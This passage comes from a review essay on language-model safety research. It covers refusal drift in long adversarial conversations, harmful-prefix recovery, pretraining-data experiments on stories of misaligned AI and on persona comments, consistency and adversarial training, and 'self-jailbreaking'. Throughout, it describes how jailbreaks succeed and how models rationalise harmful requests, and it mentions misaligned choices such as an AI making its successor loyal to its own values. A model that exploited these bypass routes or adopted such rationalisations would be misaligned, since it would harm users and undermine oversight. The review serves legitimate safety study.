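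Those gains exclude a model that reasons before answering, while the averages for task instructions include it. In their figures, the average changes over the same five models are +0.1 and −0.9 points for role instructions, and −6.6 and −8.7 for task instructions. Across all four benchmarks, every average was slightly negative and smaller than its standard deviation. More surprisingly, examples of refusal often made task instructions less effective. In Qwen3-8B, three such examples lowered the share of safe replies from 93.1% to 82.4%. The share should have risen if examples only gave evidence about which behaviour to continue. Wang and colleagues suggest that the added text draws attention away from the instruction, but they did not measure attention. None of their models has more than eight billion parameters.

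### Drift over turns

In a conversation, the model's own earlier replies are part of the context. If it has given in to one request, that reply is evidence that it will give in to the next. In the persuasion experiment, for example, models complied more often after answering an easier question.

Harmless instructions also have less effect as a conversation continues. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction, tested conversations of ten requests with an instruction given only at the start. The instruction's effect weakened in later turns with both ordinary prompting and the new method. Adding unrelated earlier turns to half of the training requests kept the method's overall score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, compared with 0.75 at the tenth turn without this change.

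Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tracked refusals over much longer conversations. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B on two harmful requests, using a second copy of each model to play a persistent user. An automated classifier judged 85% to 100% of first replies safe, depending on the model and the request. The range was 38% to 61% for the sixth reply and 15% to 44% for the fifty-first.

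The failure rate per turn rose over the conversation, which repeated chances alone would not explain. If a model failed 10% of the time at every turn, 47% of conversations would contain a failure within six replies, but only 10% of the sixth replies would be unsafe. More openly harmful messages do not explain the rise either, because the classifier rated the user's messages as safer overall later in the conversation. But an innocuous follow-up can still pursue the original aim, and Salmani and Lewis did not separate the effects of repetition, length and the model's own earlier concessions. They used only two requests and one classifier, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings.

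Drift can partly reverse as a conversation continues. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 4,000 three-turn medical conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate of what the paper calls refusal collapse, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 96.2%, so the problem extends well beyond small open models but differs greatly between products. First-turn results mostly predicted how the models ranked on refusal collapse, but the order was reversed for four of the 28 pairs of models.

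In the work on the Assistant Axis, most of the measured movement came from the user's latest message, which is another reason to doubt that drift accumulates steadily. A long history may matter mainly when the latest message prompts the model to continue it. Training can reduce drift. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) used conversations of up to ten turns to train models that accept images, and these models stayed safe for longer than models trained on single turns.

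### Do current models recover in mid-reply?

Some models can stop partway through a harmful answer after being trained to, and they have part of what they need before that training. Chua and colleagues found that signs of harm returned in a model's activations as it wrote a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that these signs become clearer as the answer gets longer. They are easiest to detect if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and much harder in the answer's own tokens.

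The point in a reply where a model learns to recover from harmful text also matters. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful. They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of extra training and measured how often it continued harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Extra training | Passage at the start | Passage in mid-refusal |
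|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from passages at any point | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training on additional ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable. Training it to recover from harmful openings also helped it recover in the middle of a reply, but much less than training on mid-reply recovery did. With all three kinds of training, longer harmful passages were harder to recover from.

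More recent methods also affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. Its staged training raised the average from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models and made them more resistant to harmful openings. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and found that their predictions diverged strongly from the base model's throughout replies to safety prompts, but changed little on general ones. Divergence shows only that the predictions changed, so finding out whether a model will stop producing harmful text once it has begun requires a test that starts from a harmful passage.

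Another approach is to protect the few tokens that decide the outcome. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an explicit safety decision before its reply. Overwriting that decision could make the reply either safer or less safe, so the decision does control what follows. The paper still treats shallow alignment as the usual condition of models in October 2026. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that some refusal behaviour is localised in particular models, but finds that this does not mean safety as a whole is a filter added on top.

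Reasoning before the reply gives a model more text in which to change course or go wrong. *Self-ReSET* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning to teach models to recover from unsafe reasoning. Without such training, longer reasoning can make replies less safe. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B gave safe replies to 75.6% of jailbreak prompts with reasoning off and 52.0% with it on. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) likewise reports that prompting standard models to reason at length made them less safe against every adversarial method it tested.

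Most of the direct evidence of recovery partway through a harmful reply comes from open models of about seven billion parameters. None of these experiments measures how often the largest current assistants recover when a harmful passage is placed at the start of their reply, so their ability to do so remains unknown.

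## Does changing the training text change how a model responds?

Most of the experiments so far test finished models with different prompts, so they do not show how much of the response comes from the training text. A more direct test is to train several models on different text, keep everything else the same, and compare their responses. Pretraining one model with 6.9 billion parameters can take about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so researchers mostly run such experiments on models of that size or smaller.

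### Stories about AI

Web text contains many novels, plot summaries and research papers in which an AI deceives people or resists being switched off. A model that learns from them how an AI usually behaves might behave the same way when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment and test for it by pretraining four models.

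Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, the last stage of pretraining, when developers add higher-quality text. The first model got ordinary text. For the second, researchers used a keyword filter to find and replace documents that discussed AI or described menacing non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining text. The third and fourth got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed an AI taking a harmful action for the third model and a good action for the fourth. Language models wrote these documents in the style of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

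The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. Articles and podcasts were the source for 2,671 of the questions, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no synthetic documents covered situations like those. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

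| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the third model's 51% does not show a tendency to choose misaligned actions. The stories it was trained on had no effect on its answers to the textbook questions. The aligned stories had a much clearer effect, which extended to situations they did not cover. However, the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the textbook questions do not show whether the effect extends to other kinds of test.

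The filter's effect is harder to interpret because the filter removed friendly and neutral discussion of AI as well as hostile discussion. The fall from 45% to 31% therefore does not show that hostile portrayals caused the higher rate. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, so their error estimates include variation across eight question formats but not chance differences between training runs, which Chang and colleagues found to be substantial for adversarial prompts.

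### What remained after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million sample conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This narrowed the gap between the model trained with aligned stories and the ordinary model but didn't close it. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with aligned stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

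The model trained on stories about misaligned AIs ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model, with or without the instruction. If models simply came to behave like the AIs they read about, it should have ended up more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to correct. But when they added such stories only near the end of training, some models stayed more misaligned after post-training, so any such benefit depends on timing.

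Aligned stories worked well whether the researchers added them throughout pretraining or only in a billion tokens of extra training at the end. After post-training, models had a misalignment rate of 13.2% with the first approach and 15.2% with the second, which used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points with either approach.

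These results are good evidence that pretraining text can change a model's tendencies, but two-option questions do not measure resistance to adversarial prompts. A model could choose the aligned action every time and still answer a harmful request written as a poem. The main experiments by Tice and colleagues do not use adversarial prompts. Their models also do not differ in how much text about experts, relatives or favours they were trained on, so the explanation that models learned to respond to persuasion from human writing remains untested.

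### Labelling and rewriting harmful text

Earlier pretraining experiments mainly measured how often models write toxic text. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues scored pretraining text on how well it matched human preferences and trained models on the text together with its scores. A model trained this way still learns from low-scoring text, but it also learns to distinguish it from high-scoring text, and a user can ask for the high-scoring kind. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Pretraining* that this method led to less toxic output than fine-tuning did, in models of about 100 million parameters.

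*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the training data made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering for general quality also made models worse at recognising toxicity, and it made their output more toxic.

Maini and colleagues tried several ways of changing the text instead of only deleting it. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, post-trained them all on data that included safety examples, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Before the mathematics fine-tuning, every model answered almost no harmful requests. The table shows the share each answered afterwards.

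| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues in which an assistant refuses | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles explaining why things are harmful | 20.0% |
| Full method, with harmful passages tagged | 8.4% |

The tag in the last row is a special token the researchers inserted at random points in harmful passages. While the model writes a reply, a search procedure can compare several continuations and discard the half most likely to lead to the tag. When the researchers introduced the tag only in post-training, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics, so most of the tag's benefit depended on the model learning it in pretraining.

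Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe text did worse because it never learned how to respond to unsafe material. That is plausible, but the safest subset also contains less varied text, and the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

The table shows how well each model's refusals survive later fine-tuning, which is narrower than resistance to adversarial wording. The test's requests are mostly direct, and the models received extra training in mathematics between the measurements that gave near-zero rates and those in the table.

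### Why some bad text can help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose a mechanism for the benefit of toxic text. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature j:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length one. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Moving the model's activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units away from informal speech. If the overlap is 0.2, the side effect is only a quarter as large.

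In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, a feature rare in the training data was more entangled than the others. As researchers added more examples of it, its entanglement fell towards the average. They reasoned that a model trained on very little toxic text may likewise represent toxicity poorly, which would make toxicity hard to remove without damaging something else.

Researchers pretrained versions of the language model Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, detected toxicity more accurately in the model with the most 4chan text than in the one with none. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more of the attention heads yielded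 very accurate probes.

Without correction, models trained on more 4chan text generated more toxic text. The researchers steered the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity. With this correction, models trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than the one trained on none. The benefit did not keep growing with the share of 4chan text, and the researchers included 25% as a deliberately excessive amount.

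Tice and colleagues cite this work to explain why their model trained with misaligned stories did better than the ordinary one after post-training. But Li and colleagues corrected their models by intervening directly on an internal direction, and nobody has shown that ordinary post-training benefits from low entanglement in the same way. In addition, they measured offensive language, which a model can avoid while still giving dangerous help.

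### Deleting knowledge

Filtering works better when the aim is to remove facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They searched each document for key terms. In one version, they deleted every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8 to 9% of the text. In another, they ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

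The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On hazardous biology, they scored no better than chance when they judged each answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because comparing the options gives clues. When the researchers added optimised strings or sample questions and answers to the prompt, the filtered models still did much worse on hazardous biology than the unfiltered one.

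Fine-tuning had little effect either. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models did not catch up with unfiltered ones. Fine-tuning can typically undo safeguards added in post-training within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's activations when it processes harmful text.

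When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

This fits the earlier point that deleting text can remove a fact but is unlikely to remove a manner of writing. In experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, broadly deleting harmful or toxic text did not reliably make a model behave better. Replacing true facts with false ones was less effective than deleting them. When O'Brien and colleagues added synthetic documents with incorrect biology to the training text, the filtered models often scored higher on tests of hazardous biology, possibly because the documents helped them guess.

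### Adding a character to pretraining

The experiments on stories and filtering leave the assistant's character to post-training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead put it into the pretraining text. They inserted a comment at a random point in about 10% of their documents, split evenly by volume between harmful and harmless text. A language model wrote the comments, which average 53 tokens, judging the preceding text in the first person according to a written list of values. Each comment comes after the special marker that later opens the assistant's turn in a chat.

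They pretrained five models of three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One had the comments throughout pretraining, one only in midtraining, and one in both. The other two had no comments, and one of these also learned nothing from harmful documents. All five then had the same post-training, which included similar comments, so differences between them must come from pretraining.

This study tested models on adversarial prompts, using eight sets of tests that included direct harmful requests, persuasive rewordings, role-play and automated attacks. In most sets, a request counted as answered if any of five replies complied. All three models trained with comments resisted better than the two trained without them. Adding comments only in midtraining worked at least as well as adding them throughout pretraining.

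The results were different for values. One test used moral dilemmas that the training text did not cover, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The model trained with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Adding comments only in midtraining gave no improvement. At a smaller scale, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, comments throughout pretraining gave an improvement of only about 2 points. Two scales are too few to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger.

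This appears to conflict with the finding by Tice and colleagues that adding text late works almost as well, but the two groups added different kinds of text. Tice and colleagues used stories about an AI making choices very similar to those in the test, while the comments were judgments of ordinary web pages and never mentioned such choices. A model may need longer training to develop a general preference about what an AI should do from comments on web pages. Neither group ran the experiment that would settle this, adding both kinds of text at both stages and using the same test.

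Minder and colleagues also tested whether the benefit was separate from ordinary refusal. Removing the refusal direction from the activations made every model vulnerable, and the models with comments lost the most. Replacing the marker before the assistant's turn had a similar effect. The comments therefore seem to strengthen the usual refusal mechanism rather than add an independent defence. The models with comments throughout pretraining still kept their lead on the value tests after these changes.

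Post-training still mattered a lot. The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training examples matched the character from pretraining. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 5% made jailbreaks succeed much less often in every model, and further increases helped only a little. The researchers conclude that post-training cannot give a model values it did not learn in pretraining. They did not test the reinforcement learning that current developers use heavily, so their results support this conclusion only for one fairly light method, training on 300,000 sample conversations.

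### Do models revert to pretrained behaviour?

One argument for changing pretraining is that a model whose safe behaviour comes only from post-training could lose it during later training, even on harmless data. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that models resist further training and tend to return to behaviour they learned in pretraining. This effect appears to grow with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

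The results of Maini and colleagues look very much like this. Before post-training, their ordinary model gave harmful completions 44% of the time and their safety-pretrained model 11%. Post-training brought both rates close to zero. After training on the mathematics problems, the rates rose to 38.8% and 8.4%, nearly back to where they started. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the tests before and after post-training used different kinds of prompt.

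Minder and colleagues found no such protection for refusals. They trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, which raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and models with comments throughout pretraining had no clear advantage. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% in every model, and this takes far less training than pretraining again. All the models got worse on the value tests, but those with comments throughout pretraining stayed ahead.

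Chemistry training could make a model answer more harmful requests simply by weakening refusals, whatever the model had learned in pretraining. Evidence that models revert to earlier behaviour therefore has to show that those with different pretraining move back towards different levels. Maini and colleagues compared two such models, but the models' refusals in the chemistry experiment did not show this pattern. An early draft of the work on AI stories also reported that harmless fine-tuning returned some models to their earlier level of misalignment, but the result disappeared with about a hundred times more fine-tuning data. The final version reports only that differences from pretraining survive such training.

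The biology experiment avoids this difficulty, because the filtered models had never learned the facts and so had no earlier knowledge to return to.

### Fine-tuning on first-person reactions

Other experiments start from a finished assistant and train it further on one kind of text. They show how that text changes the model, but not how much of its behavior came from pretraining, because every model in them had already been trained on the same human writing.

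In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of ten open models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on 343 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The reactions were written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. GPT-4o wrote the reactions from situations that a psychiatrist had adapted from clinical cases, so the training text only imitates human writing.

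The researchers gave the models a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with one reply for each belief. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how a person explains an event, the models chose the reply matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Models trained to seem incapable also chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to seem capable, on factual questions that both could answer. Their knowledge had not changed, since the two groups did equally well when "I don't know" was not an option.

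The same sentences had less effect when they were not the model's own replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were presented as another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. Minder and colleagues found something similar in pretraining, where third-person comments did little to help a small model follow the list of values. Text that a model learns to produce in its own role seems to change it more than text about someone else. The stories about aligned AI are an exception, perhaps because a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" makes the model one of the characters they describe.

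The models refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests whichever belief they had learned, and they showed almost none of the emergent misalignment that follows training on insecure code or bad advice. A change of character can therefore affect much of a model's behavior without weakening its refusals, so an unusual personality does not necessarily make a model easier to jailbreak.

### Fine-tuning on drunken writing

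Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026), in *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, asked whether models that write like drunk people also become less careful. They collected about 63,000 messages from a Reddit forum about drinking and a website of late-night texts, and fine-tuned several models on about 57,000 of them. They also gave the models a story in which someone shares a secret in confidence. Markovic (2026) reports in *"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets* that GPT-4 judged it acceptable to reveal the secret in 6% of cases before any change, 54% when told to act drunk, and 75% after fine-tuning.

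The fine-tuned GPT-4 complied with 41% of requests on a benchmark of 100 harmful requests. Shetty and colleagues also fine-tuned three open models on ordinary dialogue with added typing errors, to test whether the effect came from drunkenness or just from messy writing. The table gives the compliance rates.

| Model | Drunken messages | Ordinary dialogue with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 40% |
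| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 85% |

The paper concludes that surface style alone does not explain the harmful behaviour, but its figures give this little support. Averaged over the three models, compliance was 63% after fine-tuning on drunken messages and 58% after fine-tuning on the control text, and in Mistral the control's rate was higher. With 100 requests, a difference of 11 to 13 points between two rates is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Most of the effect may come from fine-tuning on casual text that contains no refusals. The main tables give no rate for the unmodified models, so even the size of that effect is uncertain.

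Offensive language in the messages does not seem to be the cause either. The researchers removed the toxic messages, about a fifth of the total, and repeated the fine-tuning. Compliance rose by seven points in Llama 2 and Mistral and fell by three in Llama 3.1.

### Weakening safeguards by accident

Companies often fine-tune models on specialist text without intending to change their safety. In *Accidental Misalignment*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) measured how fine-tuning affected Llama 3.1 8B's vulnerability to three automated methods of finding adversarial prompts. Before fine-tuning, the methods succeeded 18.8% of the time on average. The rate was 20.4% after fine-tuning on general instructions, 20.0% after engineering text, and 21.7% after either legal or cybersecurity text. Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples raised it to 42.5% with one dataset and 61.7% with another.

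The paper describes the specialist models as more vulnerable, but the increases are very small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 80 requests for each method, or 240 attempts in all, so an increase from 18.8% to 21.7% would be seven more successes, which could be due to chance. For two other models, harmless or specialist fine-tuning raised the success rate by at most about one point. The effect of the harmful examples is far too large to be chance, and it agrees with the earlier finding that 100 harmful examples undid most of Llama 2's refusals.

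Pandey and colleagues also looked for features of the training text that predict how often attacks succeed. Success rates were higher when the replies in the training text were longer or more toxic. But these correlations rest on only six datasets, and the two harmful ones account for nearly all of the variation, so any other feature that distinguishes those two would also correlate with success rates.

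Fine-tuning on harmless data did much more damage in the mathematics and chemistry experiments. Training length may be part of the reason, since Pandey and colleagues stopped each run once it reached a fixed, fairly modest level of fit. The models and tests also differed. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on its own documents therefore can't rely on any of these figures and has to measure refusals again afterwards.

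## Can a model be trained to resist misleading wording and still use honest context?

Users can describe themselves and their purposes however they like, whatever text a developer chooses for pretraining. A model can't ignore these descriptions, because they often change the right answer. A nurse who asks about the maximum dose of a medicine needs a different reply from a parent whose child has just swallowed some. A model should write a threatening letter for a novelist's crime story, but not for someone who plans to post it to a neighbour.

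### When everyone can copy a cue

Suppose one in 1,000 people who send a certain request means harm, and that 20% of the honest askers and 2% of the harmful ones mention a profession. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who mentions a profession means harm is

(0.001 × 0.02) / (0.001 × 0.02 + 0.999 × 0.20) ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. The mention lowers the risk tenfold, so a model is right to take it into account. But if harmful askers discover that the mention works, they will all start to include it. The chance then becomes

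(0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.20) ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. The same words that used to be reassuring now make harm five times as likely as it is for the average asker.

Whether the model should answer also depends on the stakes. If helping one harmful asker does as much damage as helping 2,000 honest ones does good, answering is worthwhile only when the risk that the asker is harmful is below about 1 in 2,000. At first, the model should help people who mention a profession and decline the rest, whose risk is about 1 in 800. Once harmful askers copy the mention, it should do the opposite, until they notice and drop the mention again. A cue that is easy to copy therefore tends to lose its value, and honest professionals lose the benefit of mentioning their profession.

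Most people who mention their job in ordinary text have no reason to lie about it, so a model trained on this text will tend to give such claims too much weight when someone is trying to get past a refusal. If the stakes are high enough, the model should ignore the claim altogether. For example, if one harmful answer outweighs a million helpful ones, even a 1 in 10,000 risk of a harmful answer is too high. For most other requests, ignoring context does more harm than good.

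### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to two versions of a prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to harmful requests in four steps:

1. Take a plain harmful request and save the refusal that the model gives.
2. Reword the request, for instance as role-play, or hide it in a list of harmless requests.
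3. Keep the pair only if the model answers the reworded version.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the saved refusal in reply to the reworded version.

The model generates its own target replies, so a developer who changes the rules doesn't have to write new replies or reuse outdated ones from an older model. For sycophancy, the plain prompt is a factual question, and the reworded prompt adds a wrong answer that the user prefers.

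Irpan and colleagues also tried training the activations instead of the replies. For the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share, this method penalises the squared distance

‖h(reworded) − h(plain)‖²,

where h(plain) comes from the original model and stays fixed.

Depending on the model, 830 to 1,330 pairs were enough for training. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. The harmless requests all look harmful, and those in the last row also resemble jailbreaks in style.

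| Test | Before | Training on replies | Training on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training on replies stopped nearly all the jailbreaks in the first test, but Gemini also stopped answering a quarter of the harmless requests in the last row. Every jailbreak pair in the training data ends in a refusal. A model can fit such data either by ignoring unusual wording or by treating it as a sign of harm. If Gemini had only learned to ignore the wording, it would still answer harmless requests in the same style, so it seems to have learned, at least partly, to treat unusual wording as a sign of harm.

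Another of their measurements suggests the model does not simply ignore the added text. When they trained Gemma 3 4B on replies to reduce sycophancy, its activations on the two versions of a prompt moved further apart, even as its replies became more alike.

Training a model to resist misleading wording may not have to make it refuse more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best balance on other tests, and milder settings caused fewer of these refusals. They also left out the usual remedy, which is to train the model to answer harmless requests that look harmful. They expect this remedy to solve the problem but did not test it. They warn that models trained to resist misleading wording could also learn to ignore too much of a prompt.

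### Training on the model's own mistakes

In that method, the target replies are fixed before training begins. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that fixed replies lead models to memorise the surface of the examples. Their version starts with two copies of one model, a student that learns and a teacher that stays frozen. The student gets the reworded prompt and writes a reply. The teacher gets the plain prompt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token of that same reply. Training then reduces the average of

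log p_student(token | reworded prompt) − log p_teacher(token | plain prompt),

where both probabilities also depend on the reply so far. If the student gives a compliant first word a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the difference is log 60, or about 4.1, and training makes that word less likely. If the two agree, nothing changes. The student writes new replies throughout training, so the corrections always apply to mistakes it currently makes.

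The teacher can only correct what it would do differently. If it would also continue a harmful answer once one had begun, it provides little correction on the later tokens. The method therefore does not obviously replace training a model to recover from a harmful opening.

Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests, each with a reworded version, and tested them on other requests. Both methods worked almost perfectly against a fixed set of rewordings. They then trained a separate attacker model against each finished model and gave the attacker up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests. The table shows how many requests each attacker got the model to answer, and the models' scores on ability tests.

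| Model | Training | Attack success | Science | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed replies | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Own replies | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed replies | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Own replies | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
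| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fixed replies | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Own replies | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The zero for gpt-oss-20b trained on fixed replies is not a real success, because the model can hardly answer anything, including harmful requests. It scored 3.5% on the science test, where guessing among the four options for each question would score about 25%.

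The new method is clearly better than the old one on these models, but "minimal capability degradation" understates the losses. Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points in both science and mathematics. All three models also lost 8 to 16 points on a test of whether replies obey explicit instructions in the prompt, such as a limit on length. Models should use this kind of context, so the drop is what one would expect if they had learned to ignore too much. It could also be a side effect of repeating the same 100 examples 5 to 18 times.

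The training prompts were role-plays and invented scenarios, and the attacker started from examples of the same kind. The near-zero attack rates therefore show that the models resist new wordings of such prompts, but not that they would resist encoded text or optimised strings.

Han and colleagues also trained models to resist users who suggest a wrong answer, using 14,222 pairs of prompts. Averaged over three models, this training reduced the share of replies that gave the suggested answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% after training on fixed replies. The models would have given some of these wrong answers without any suggestion, so the suggestion accounted for only part of each share, about 9.7 percentage points before training and 2.4 after.

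Every suggestion in the training and the test was wrong, so a model could do well by learning to distrust whatever the user suggests. Users are often right outside such a test. Adding correct suggestions to the test would show whether the trained models still treat the user's opinion as evidence.

The same method can also train a model to act as if it had context that its prompt lacks. In a third experiment, the teacher's prompt contained a relevant safety fact, such as which foods can choke a small child, and the student's prompt did not. The student learned to mention such hazards without being asked, even in subjects the training had not covered. So the choice of prompt pairs determines what the model learns to do with context. To learn when an honest reason should change its answer, a model would also need pairs that should get different replies, and neither study's jailbreak training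 includes any.

### Does adversarial training scale?

Adversarial training is a more general approach. Developers search for inputs that make the current model fail, add them to the training data, train the model, and repeat. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how well this works in models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. Most of the models were classifiers, which sort text into two categories such as spam and ordinary email. A successful attack on a classifier is easy to define, because it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The attacks added short optimised strings to the text.

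Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more resistant to the attack. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, then trained it on 1,000 examples that mixed attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same level of resistance, but they used more computing power in total.

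An attacker can also use more computing power. For a model of fixed size, the computing power needed to keep a 2% success rate grew more slowly than the amount used for defence. If it grew with the square root of that amount, for example, doubling the defender's computing power would require only 41% more from the attacker, so an attacker who also doubled theirs would come out ahead. But the larger the model, the more computing power an attack needed relative to the defence. If that trend continues well beyond 12 billion parameters, defence could eventually need less computing power than attack, though the models in the study did not reach that point.

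How well the training carries over to new attacks depends on how those attacks differ from the ones used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models to resist adversarial strings placed at the end of the text. This resistance carried over fully to a weaker search method that also put its strings at the end. When the researchers moved the string to 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model resisted reliably.

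These strings are equally meaningless wherever they appear, so the models had learned something tied to position. This is a small example of the mismatch between what safety training covers and what a model can read. A person who rewords a request usually changes much more than the position of a few tokens. Larger models did better with the 90% position, which suggests that scale widens the range of attacks that training covers, but these experiments give no reason to expect that range to include every kind of rewording.

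### Models that invent innocent reasons

Misleading context can also come from the model itself. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models that had been further trained to reason through mathematics or programming problems. When these models received a plainly harmful request, their written reasoning often supplied an innocent explanation for it. For example, when asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the prompt suggested this.

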